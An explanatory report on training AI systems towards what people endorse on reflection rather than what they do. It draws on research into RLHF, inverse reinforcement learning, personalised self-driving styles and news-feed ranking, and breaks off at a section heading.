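# Training AI on what people aspire to rather than what they do

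## What people do, what they approve and what they endorse on reflection

Most AI systems that deal with people learn from records of human behaviour, such as the text people wrote, the links they opened and the answers they marked as better. These records include people's lapses as well as their skills. One line of research therefore tries to train systems on the behaviour people would endorse after thinking about it, which often differs from what they do. For example, a woman might open a news app on the train home most evenings, meaning to read about the budget, and spend twenty minutes on a celebrity divorce instead. If a friend asked, she would sincerely say that she wants to read serious reporting, but an app that learns from her clicks will show her more celebrity news.

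*Conduct* is what a person does. For example, this reader might open gossip 80 times out of 100. *In-the-moment approval* is a rating or preference she gives before she knows the consequences or has thought the matter over, such as a thumbs-up on the divorce story. Her *stated ideal* is what she says she would want to do, or would want the app to do. *Reflective endorsement* is what she still approves of after thinking it over with the relevant facts in view. *The gap* is the measured difference between her conduct, or her in-the-moment approval, and what she endorses on reflection.

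Any two of the four can differ. She opens a story and rates it poorly a minute later because it was thin, so her conduct and her approval differ. She opens the next story, a piece of gossip, and gives it a thumbs-up, although that morning she told a survey that she wanted less gossip. Her stated ideal now conflicts with both her approval and her conduct. Suppose the app follows her stated ideal and shows her only long reports. After a month she has nearly stopped reading, and she notices that gossip was what she used to talk about with her sister. On reflection she wants two good reports a day and some gossip, which differs from both her stated ideal and her old conduct. What she endorses on reflection can also differ from her approval of a single item, as when she gives five stars to a report on a miracle drug and later learns that the drug doesn't work.

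Economists and psychologists make similar distinctions under other names. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices, from stated preferences, which people report, and from idealised preferences, which people would have with full information, enough time and no pressure. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues) distinguishes "wants" from "shoulds", and gives the example of Netflix users who fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes four layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and identity to abstract values. Franklin and colleagues are wary of treating idealised preferences as the real ones, because the conditions that make a preference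 "ideal" are themselves a matter of preference (some people feel that their true wishes come out in emotional moments), and because a faint wish to be different should not automatically override a strong desire. Philosophical theories of idealised values and the proposal called coherent extrapolated volition address this dispute, but the working definition above is enough for measuring a gap.

### How systems learn from people

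Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce the actions of people, called demonstrators. Developers record what the demonstrators did in different situations, fit a model that predicts the action from the situation, and have the system take the predicted action. A program that imitated the reader would pick gossip eight times in ten. The first stage of training a language model works the same way on a vast scale, where the action is the next piece of human text, and the resulting model copies more than anyone wants. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a large Llama model that had completed only this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009, much like a badly scraped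 web page.

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what a person is trying to achieve from their actions. They assume that the person is pursuing some reward, a number attached to each outcome, and write down a rule for how someone with a given reward would behave. They then use the rule to estimate the reward from observed actions. A system can pursue that reward by its own means, and may do better at it than the person did. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relates the method to economists' practice of inferring preferences from choices. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a wrong reward does no harm if the aim is only to imitate and the right behaviour comes out, but is a failure if the aim is to learn what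 somebody wants. An estimate based on a reader's clicks will also reflect any errors in the rule's account of why she clicks. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) analyses a platform that can observe only engagement, and finds that users can have long sessions and get very little out of them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces demonstrations with judgements. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then show people two answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that tends to score preferred answers higher. Finally, the reward model scores the language model's answers, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence that includes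 training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. It mostly shapes style and subtler preferences that are hard to write down.

The reward model learns what raters approve of in the moment. A "preferred" answer is only one that a rater judged better than the other answer on the screen, and both may be wrong. Raters also tend to favour answers that open well, are long or agree with their own views, and the finished model easily picks up these biases. If the news app learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of clicks, it would learn what pleases the reader at first glance. Those ratings may be better than clicks, but they still don't show what she would approve of after thinking it over.

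### The noisy-choice formula

Reward inference and RLHF both need a rule that connects what a person wants with what the person picks. The usual one is

P(a) ∝ exp(β · U(a))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, U(a) is how much the person values it, and β (beta) expresses how reliably value governs choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality. When there are only two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, and RLHF reward models normally rest on that version:

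P(a rather than b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (U(a) − U(b))))

The formula has a reasonable justification. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it for a person who settles for "good enough". The formula follows if the observer knows only how far the person's choices fall short of the best on average and assumes nothing else.

The reader opens gossip four times as often as a report, so under this formula β · (U(gossip) − U(report)) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. For any positive β, the formula therefore implies that she values gossip more. It always gives the worse of two options less than half of the choices, so her twenty reports count as slips and her eighty pieces of gossip count as what she wants.

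Real lapses often run the other way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model might predict this person's behaviour well and still miss what they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds framing effects, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities, which push choices in a consistent direction, unlike random error. However, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that many known biases can be approximated well enough by fitting β to the data instead of assuming a value. That should work where a bias makes choices less reliable without reversing them. It doesn't help with the gossip reader, because a fitted β would change only the strength of her supposed love of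 gossip.

Ratings, like clicks, can be a poor guide to what people prefer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two public datasets in which the same person had scored identical or very similar items. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100. That alone could be random noise. But in the dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored items about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, and removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Adding more raters does not cancel out errors that lean in one direction. Part of this pattern may arise because raters who score everything near the top of the scale have little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters would yield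 a better reward model.

### Why choices alone cannot settle what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no analysis can recover both the reader's preferences and her weaknesses from her clicks alone. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which stands for everything that turns wishes into actions, including intelligence, habit and bias. An observer sees only the actions. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, they choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

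Each of the following accounts of the reader predicts exactly 80% gossip.

| What she prefers | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Gossip, by 1.39 | Noisy choice with β = 1 |
| Reports, by 1.39 | Noisy choice with β = −1, so that she tends to pick what she values less |
| Reports, by 1 | Noisy choice with β = 1, but a gossip headline gains a pull of 2.39 at the moment of choice |
| Neither | Pure routine, which happens to land on gossip 80% of the time |

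A helpful app shows her gossip on the first account and reports on the second and third. The first two accounts are mirror images, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that every account has a mirror image that produces the same behaviour. It reverses the reward and also reverses the planner, which then chooses the option with the lowest reward instead of the highest.

The paper shows that choosing the simplest account would not rule out the mirrored one. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account, the mirrored account is about as simple as the original, because it adds only two minus signs. Accounts that nobody would believe, such as a person with no preferences at all who merely executes the behaviour, are among the shortest available. The paper conjectures that a faithful account is longer because it has to include far more detail, such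 as why an irrelevant number sways people's bids more for chocolate than for wine, and supports this with qualitative arguments. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, but the mirror-image result does not depend on the conjecture and is enough to show that simplicity cannot distinguish the original account from its mirror image.

People often agree when they judge each other's lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. A machine also needs assumptions of this kind, and its conclusions depend heavily on which ones it uses. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, but that an observer can identify the reward if the person is fully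 rational and the observer designs the tasks. Evans and colleagues assumed instead that people may hold false beliefs and give in to temptation. When a simulated diner chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, their program put the probability that the diner preferred the café at 0.59. A version that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts from the same three meals.

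Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, simulated raters who picked a biased answer over the correct one three times out of four. The questions were ones that invite errors such as anchoring, where a first impression skews the answer. A model trained on these labels with ordinary RLHF answered 1.8% of test questions correctly. In a second run, a separate language model judged how likely each label was to reflect a bias, and training used a lower β for the suspect labels. Accuracy rose to 67.6%. The extra information came from the judge, so the gain depended on how well it detected each type of bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points for the types it detected well, but by at most one point for the four types on which it was close to guessing.

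So conduct has to be combined with either an assumption about how people go wrong or another signal about what they want. Which one works depends on why their conduct fell short of what they wanted.

### Three sources of the gap

Sometimes the person is mistaken about the facts. The reader skips the budget article because she wrongly thinks it is behind a paywall, or taps "Minister's secret life" hoping to read about politics. The right information would change what she does without any change in her preferences or willpower. An observer who does not know what she believes will misread her preferences. Evans and colleagues give the example of a diner who walks towards a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed.

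People sometimes know the facts and still act against what they would endorse on reflection, from weak will or habit. Skalse and Abate illustrate weak will with a gym membership. Buying it has a value of −1, exercising −16, and the later benefit +30. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. At home, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, more than the 0 for staying away, so the person joins. At the gym door, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home, though only the timing has changed. Exponential discounting, which shrinks value by a constant factor per step, is the only kind that never produces such reversals, and most work on reward inference assumes it. Skalse and Abate prove that for people who discount in any other way, behaviour generally does not reveal enough about their preferences to work out which course of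 action would serve them best. On habit, Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards they used the site 22% less than before and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of the earlier use had been routine.

The remaining source is lack of skill. The reader may want to follow the economy but be unable to get through an article on bond yields. Franklin and colleagues adopt a scheme from behavioural science in which any behaviour requires capability and opportunity as well as motivation, so the absence of a behaviour is weak evidence that a person does not want to do it. Skill matters especially for imitation learning, because the data include only what demonstrators can do. Asking people to compare answers partly avoids this problem because, as Lambert observes, they find it far easier to tell a good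 answer from a bad one than to write a good one. False beliefs still affect comparisons, since a rater who is wrong about the facts will prefer the wrong answer.

A click on an entertainment story can have several explanations. Morewedge and colleagues imagine a reader who values news about the economy and the climate but reads entertainment because it is all she can manage after work, because her friends talk about it, or because she doubts her grasp of economics. They add that she may simply like entertainment. A designer who assumes that whatever people enjoy differs from what they aspire to will see conflicts that do not exist.

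### Measuring endorsement

Nobody can observe reflective endorsement directly, and researchers approximate it in four ways:

- They ask beforehand, while the temptation is still at a distance. A watch list is a record of this sort. It helps against weak will, but the person does not yet know how things will turn out.
- They let people revise. The reader goes over last night's list and strikes out what she regrets. The revision starts from what is already there, so it may stay closer to the first version than a fresh choice would.
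- They ask after the outcome, once the miracle drug has failed. This deals with false beliefs about consequences. On the other hand, people tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, an effect that Kanwal and Tran trace through decades of psychology.
- They ask about an ideal: what should a good feed contain, or what would a better version of you do?

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), young adults in the United States had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among comparable posts according to what they wanted in their ideal feed. They engaged no more with high-quality sources than with low-quality ones, but gave the high-quality sources significantly more coins. The final sample was only 20 people, and the study had screened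 out those who showed no gap between their engagement and their stated preferences, so its averages overstate the gap among young people at large.

Stated ideals can mislead as well. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important influence on when they wanted help, but it had almost no correlation with their choices. They ranked effort lower, though it had the strongest correlation (0.597). It is at least as likely that they did not know what influenced them as that urgency ought to matter to them and their choices were mistaken. The wording of a question also affects the answer. People favour a treatment when they hear its survival rate and oppose it when they hear the equivalent death rate. Morewedge and colleagues therefore recommend combining what people say with what they do, and do not think surveys can replace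 behaviour.

With some measure of endorsement in hand, one can ask how much a training method achieves. The *share of the gap closed* is the improvement a method makes over copying conduct, divided by the improvement that full endorsement would bring:

share = (method − conduct) / (endorsement − conduct)

Suppose the reader, after a week's thought, rates three feeds out of 10. She gives 4 to the feed built from her clicks, 8 to the one she carefully put together herself, and 7 to the one from a new method. The share of the gap that the new method closes is (7 − 4) / (8 − 4), or 75%. The formula should use ratings like these rather than, say, the percentage of serious articles, because a feed with more serious articles than she wants would then score above 100%.

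The share of the gap that a method closes depends on the starting point. In the experiment by Horter and colleagues, if a perfect score counts as full endorsement, the method closed (67.6 − 1.8) / (100 − 1.8), or 67%, of the gap left by ordinary RLHF on biased labels. Measured from the same model before any such training, when it already answered 42.4% correctly, the share is 44%. All these figures are available because the raters were simulated and the right answers were known in advance. Few studies of real people measure them all. Kim and colleagues recorded what people did and what their ideals were but didn't train a recommender. Studies that do train one often compare it with an older system without measuring how people would rate an outcome they fully endorsed, so they can show that a method helped but not how much of the gap is left.

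## Cars that drive more cautiously than their owners

Researchers have used driving simulators to test whether people like their own driving when they are passengers. The simulator records how someone drives, and the same person later rides in a simulated car that drives the same way. Much of the work on personalised self-driving cars assumes that people like being driven the way they drive. It infers a person's style from recorded driving and gives it to the car, so an aggressive driver gets an aggressive car.

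*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption on 15 students. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile virtual track in a simulator, performing 14 manoeuvres such as merging onto an expressway or turning left at a light. The students later returned as passengers and watched four simulated cars carry out some of the same manoeuvres. One car replayed the student's own driving, one replayed a different student's, one drove aggressively and one drove defensively. The students weren't told that any of the driving was theirs.

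In pilot runs, people recognised their own driving by quirks the simulator had caused, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the brake and steering, changed the scenery, shuffled the order of the manoeuvres and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble on the expressway without changing the distances between cars. Students then rated every car for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

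### The defensiveness score

Basu and colleagues scored how cautious each drive was so that they could compare a student's own driving with the driving that student preferred. They took several measurements for each manoeuvre, including the distance at which the driver began braking for a junction, the top speed in a turn, and time headway, which is the gap to the car in front divided by speed. A driver 30 metres behind at 15 metres per second has a headway of two seconds. They reversed the sign of the speeds so that a higher number always meant more caution, put all the measurements on a common scale and averaged them. On this defensiveness score, 13 of the 15 students fell between the aggressive car and the defensive one.

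The cars that students most wanted for everyday use scored higher than the students' own driving. The difference was statistically significant (p = .0121, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1.2% of the time). Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks.

Most students thought they were choosing their own driving style. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of them preferred the car they had judged most like themselves. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at .86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, but the defensiveness of the believed style correlated at only .40 with that of their actual style. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of students misidentified their own style, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing among four cars.

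This is a problem for imitation learning, and asking for better demonstrations may not solve it. If an engineer asks drivers to show the car how they would like it to drive, those who believe they already drive that way have no reason to change anything, and the recording will contain their usual short gaps and late braking. They are unaware of their habits, unlike the reader who knows that she opens gossip. This is an inference from the results of Basu and colleagues, who didn't ask anyone to demonstrate an ideal, but they draw much the same conclusion and recommend that cars also learn from other kinds of guidance.

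Questionnaires about driving have a similar weakness. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (Haselberger, Schick and Müller, 2024) compared 62 German drivers' answers to a standard driving-style questionnaire with measurements taken as they drove a sensor-equipped car on real roads. The answers correlated only modestly with what the drivers did, mainly with how sharply they accelerated.

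### How far to trust the result

Fifteen students, 12 of them aged 18 to 24, are a small and unusual sample of drivers. The significance test also counted each student several times, at least once per task. Ratings by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests. A student who chose their own driving three times out of four would still count as preferring another style "on at least one task."

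The result was significant on only two of the four tasks, changing lanes with a fast car approaching and turning left after stopping at a light. On the task where a car ahead slowed down and forced a lane change, students on average preferred more aggressive driving than their own. Several had left more room there than the defensive car did, and some disliked this when they saw it replayed. Watching a replay of their own driving, one student remarked that "we gave a lot of room" and that they would probably have given less.

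The study could show only which of the four cars each student preferred. A student who wanted to be driven slightly more carefully than they drive might have had to choose between their own style and one that was far more careful.

I think the .86 correlation needs the most caution.

Students rated similarity and preference in the same interview, and someone who enjoys a ride may conclude it was their own driving. The researchers had also worked hard to disguise the replays, which would cause more mistakes.

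Later experiments avoided some of these weaknesses. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a simulator that moves with the car. They secretly recorded how people steered along a winding country road while the computer controlled the speed. The 32 people who finished then rode with four kinds of steering, in dry weather and in rain.

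| Steering | Comfort, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Passive: cuts corners little and moves away from oncoming trucks | 8.40 |
| Always in the centre of the lane | 7.92 |
| Replay of the person's own steering | 7.06 |
| Sporty | 5.80 |

People were also more satisfied with the passive style than with a replay of their own steering, and trusted it more. They labelled the replay "similar to mine" 48.4% of the time, with four labels to choose from, and only 18% said afterwards that they had distinctly recognised it. However, an exact replay keeps every clumsy correction, and half of the participants had never driven a simulator before. Some of them may have rated the replay lower because it reproduced their inexperience with the simulator.

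Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, addressed the limited choice of styles. Their 14 participants drove a simulated motorway, then rode along it in an automated car and adjusted its style on a screen until it suited them. The styles they settled on were slower and smoother than their own driving and left larger gaps. The automated cars also kept closer to the centre of the lane, but the paper doesn't list lane position among the settings, so that difference probably came from the car's software.

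*Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and colleagues, 2023), however, reviews several studies in which people preferred a car that drove as they did. In one of them, older people, whose driving had slowed with age, preferred a car that tended to drive faster than they did. Their own driving fell short of what they wanted because they had lost ability, so a rule that always made the car more cautious than its owner would have served them badly.

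### Drivers and passengers

Perhaps people who are happy with their own brisk driving still want a gentler ride when they are passengers. Basu and colleagues expected their result for this reason, and cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues cite evidence that people find a car's movements more demanding when it drives itself. That might also explain why people fail to recognise their own driving, because a faithful replay would feel rougher than the drive they remember.

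Surveys suggest that trust accounts for part of the difference. *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?* (Craig and Nojoumian, 2021) asked 352 people how they drove and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. Each answer was scored 0 for cautious, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for aggressive, and the scores were averaged over six matching questions. People's own driving averaged 0.482, and the driving they wanted from the car averaged 0.381. The reduction was smaller for men (0.497 to 0.439) than for women (0.470 to 0.336).

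Among people who said they trusted or somewhat trusted self-driving cars, the two scores did not differ significantly. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that this group wants a car that matches their own driving, although failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Delmas and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 103 French speakers to name speeds for written scenarios. Those with the least trust wanted the car to go slower than they would drive themselves, while those with the most trust wanted nearly the same speed.

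These answers also complicate the account of Basu and colleagues, whose students preferred the driving they believed to be their own. The survey respondents could also only describe their driving as they believed it to be, but on average they wanted the car to drive more gently than that. Distrust of the machine can explain this difference, but a mistaken view of their own driving cannot.

If the effect came entirely from being a passenger, these studies would not have found a gap between how people drive and how they want to drive. A researcher could test this by showing people measurements of their own driving and asking whether they would want to change it, but neither Basu and colleagues nor the later studies did so. They mostly recorded approval straight after a ride or an answer about an imagined one. The distinction matters less to a carmaker, because the owner of a self-driving car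 is a passenger, and copying the owner's driving can give the wrong result under either explanation.

### Training on corrected driving

When drivers take over from an assistance system, they show what they want changed about how the car drives them. But they often react late and then overreact, so two studies from 2026 adjusted these corrections before training on them.

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, worked with a Porsche system that controls speed and never exceeds the speed limit. When a driver corrected the speed with a pedal, their program moved the start of the correction up to three seconds earlier, averaged the driver's speed with the system's and smoothed the result. If the system drove at 80 km/h and the driver sped up to 100, it would choose about 90 next time. In a simulator,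 43 people rated their satisfaction with the standard system at 3.69 out of 5 and with the adaptive one at 4.27. The share of driving time they spent correcting the system fell from 54.68% to 22.97%.

All participants tried the standard system first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The study also did not test a version that copied the corrections exactly. The adaptive system could learn to break the speed limit. A correction shows what a driver wants at that moment, and a driver who speeds when late for work may not want the car to speed every day.

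In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 takeovers, in which drivers in Chinese cities took control from the car. For the moments before each takeover, they generated alternative paths, some by starting the driver's correction earlier and others by varying the car's own plans. They trained a scoring model to favour paths close to good recorded driving and penalise what the car was doing just before the driver took over. When an alternative scored clearly higher than the recorded path, they trained on the alternative instead. In reconstructions of real traffic scenes, the original model succeeded 70.87% of the time, a model that imitated the takeovers directly 75.30%, and the new model 81.60%. If 100% success is treated as full endorsement, the new method closed about 26% of the gap left by direct imitation.

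Another approach scores driving against a fixed list of requirements. In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found human drivers in a widely used dataset turning left against a traffic light in Las Vegas and driving on the wrong side of the road in Singapore. Their system starts from the human path, tries variations and learns from a reward for safety, progress and comfort. In scenes where the human had scored below 80 out of 100, it raised the average score from 50.0 to 60.8. Compliance with traffic lights improved from 70.4 to 77.5, though one comfort measure got worse. *DriveZero* (2026) does not use human paths as training targets, and it outscores the human driver on an earlier version of the same benchmark. In both cases engineers chose what counts as good driving, and neither score was fitted to what the drivers themselves would endorse. Few drivers would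 defend running a red light, but they differ on how much comfort to give up for a faster journey.

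## News and social media feeds ranked by what people say they want

Unlike many people in the simulator studies, who did not recognise their own driving, social media users tend to know their scrolling habits and complain about them. Yet companies still rank posts largely by predicted engagement (clicks, likes, replies and viewing time), so feeds reflect what users do. Several research groups have tried ranking posts by what users say they want instead, and one has tested this in a randomised experiment with thousands of readers.

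### Two selves in one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, explains how a feed can get worse for its users while its engagement figures improve. The company in their model cares only about its users' welfare, but it wrongly assumes that their behaviour shows what they want. The paper compares the company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. Refilling it would have been fine if it had held salad, but the guest who emptied the bowl of chips was hoping that someone would take it away.

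The model splits each user into two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a reflective self thinks ahead. The user goes through a stream of items, and four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. On average it wants 1/(1 − q) items.
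- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.

If an item hooks the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, and each one still costs W in lost time. From these definitions it follows that

average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

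average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

where p/(1 − p) is the average number of surplus items, which the user sees only because the one before hooked her.

Suppose an average post is worth 1.5 to the news reader's reflective self, her time is worth 1 per post, and she wants ten posts (q = 0.9).

| Feed | p | Posts she wants | Posts she sees | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
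| More tempting | 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| More satisfying | 0.5 | 13 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Most tempting | 0.9 | 10 | 19 | −4 |

The more tempting feed and the more satisfying feed both lengthen her average session from 11 posts to 14, so a company that judges new rankings by session length would see no difference between them. But the more tempting feed cuts her benefit by three quarters, while the more satisfying one raises it by more than a third. On the most tempting feed, she would see 19 posts if she opened it, but her reflective self foresees the loss, so she stops opening the app. As the company makes its posts more tempting, her sessions lengthen until p reaches about 0.83, when she quits. The paper uses this to explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

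The model counts only the reflective self's benefit, not the impulsive self's pleasure. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some normative assumption of this kind is unavoidable, but a reader who simply likes gossip might reject this one. The paper does allow that a post can tempt the impulsive self and also be worth reading. A company needs some information besides engagement to tell such posts from those that are only tempting, and the paper argues that even a little would help. An obvious way to get it is to ask people.

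### "Actually" and "ideally"

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built two news recommenders that differed only in what they predicted. One predicted how much people actually wanted to read an article, and the other predicted how much they ideally wanted to read it. In a training study, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts linking to news articles. For each article, they rated on 100-point scales how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. They also answered two questions: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?"

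The researchers set aside ten articles for which the two answers differed greatly. For each of the ten, they trained one model to predict the "actual" answer and another to predict the "ideal" answer, using only a person's read-now and read-later marks for the other 42 articles. The predictions were off by about 25 points on average, but the article that the models ranked first was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick.

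For about half of the training sample, the two models would have recommended different articles. Among these people, the "ideal" pick scored 14.8 points higher than the "actual" pick on the ideal question and only 4.4 points lower on the actual question. Following people's ideals would therefore have given them articles they felt like reading almost as much.

The main experiment had 6,488 new participants, who gave read-now and read-later marks for the same 42 articles but did not answer the two questions from the training study. Each person was then recommended one of the ten remaining articles. Depending on the group, this was the article the models predicted they would "actually" want most, the one they would "ideally" want most, or a random one. Participants rated the recommendation and chose between reading it and reading a random one of the ten. Whatever they chose, they then read the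 recommended article and rated the experience.

Both kinds of tailored recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. The researchers then compared the two with each other among the 2,504 people who would have received a different article in the other group. Ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| | "Actual" pick | "Ideal" pick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
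| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Khambatta and colleagues had registered 11 predictions before collecting the data, and ten of them held. Contrary to the other prediction, "actual" picks did not make people any keener to read similar articles in future. The "ideal" recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the "actual" one was more likely to suggest a story about a salacious paternity scandal.

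The 2,504 people came from only two of the three groups. If the groups were equal in size, those two contained about 4,325 people, so the recommendations differed for about 58% of them. Both this figure and the 50% in the training study are probably too high for news in general, because the researchers chose the ten articles for causing disagreement.

The gain in feeling better off, 0.71 points, is the largest difference among the ratings in the table, but even the "ideal" articles scored slightly below the middle of the scale. The willingness to pay was hypothetical, and almost half of the people in a pilot study would have paid nothing. The researchers trained the "actual" recommender on answers to a question, so it only approximates a click-based feed. Nobody in the main experiment received an article they had picked as ideal themselves, so the share of the gap closed is unknown.

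The training data suggest that people's ideals may not differ much, although Khambatta and colleagues describe their method as serving each person's unique ideals. With these ten articles, recommending the one with the highest average "ideal" score to everyone would have scored 65.1 points on that question, nearly as high as the personalised picks (68.3). Personalisation added about twice as much on the "actual" question (6.6 points).

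### What Twitter's ranking added

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied a feed that people already used. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Users then answered questions about all of these tweets, with the two lists mixed in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

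People choose whom to follow, so a feed might be full of angry posts only because its owner follows angry people. Milli and colleagues could estimate what the ranking added by comparing the ranked list with the chronological one. They report the differences in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is how much a user's chronological timeline typically differs from the average.

The ranking raised expressed anger by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), anxiety by 0.23 and sadness by 0.22. Among political tweets alone, expressed anger rose by 0.75 SD. Partisanship and hostility towards the other political side each rose by 0.24 SD. After reading the selected tweets, people felt worse about the other side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). By the usual conventions, only the effects on anger are moderate or larger.

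Overall, users wanted the tweets picked by the engagement ranking slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18 SD). The audit therefore found evidence of a gap between engagement and stated preference only for politics, which made up a third of the answers when users named the main subjects of the tweets they had seen.

The researchers then used the answers to simulate a feed ranked by stated preference. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want it. From each person's twenty or so tweets, the researchers kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. The simulated feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

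The simulated feed was less partisan and hostile almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same, and users felt no better about those opponents. When people judged tweets one at a time, they kept the attacks they agreed with. A platform that followed such answers could reinforce echo chambers. Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. A preference for one's own political side may be something people endorse on reflection, rather than just a reflex.

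When two tweets had the same score, a second version of the simulation chose the one without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced the amplification of hostile tweets and did not increase exposure to the user's own side. Ties are common with only three possible scores, so the rule could change the feed considerably without overriding any preference the user stated.

These simulations were exploratory and drew on a small pool of tweets. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so the opponents' tweets may have been unusually unpleasant, and users might have welcomed more civil ones. The simulations also used each person's own answer about every tweet. A working platform would have to predict those answers for thousands of candidate tweets, which would probably make its ranking less accurate.

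### Replies as a sign of interest

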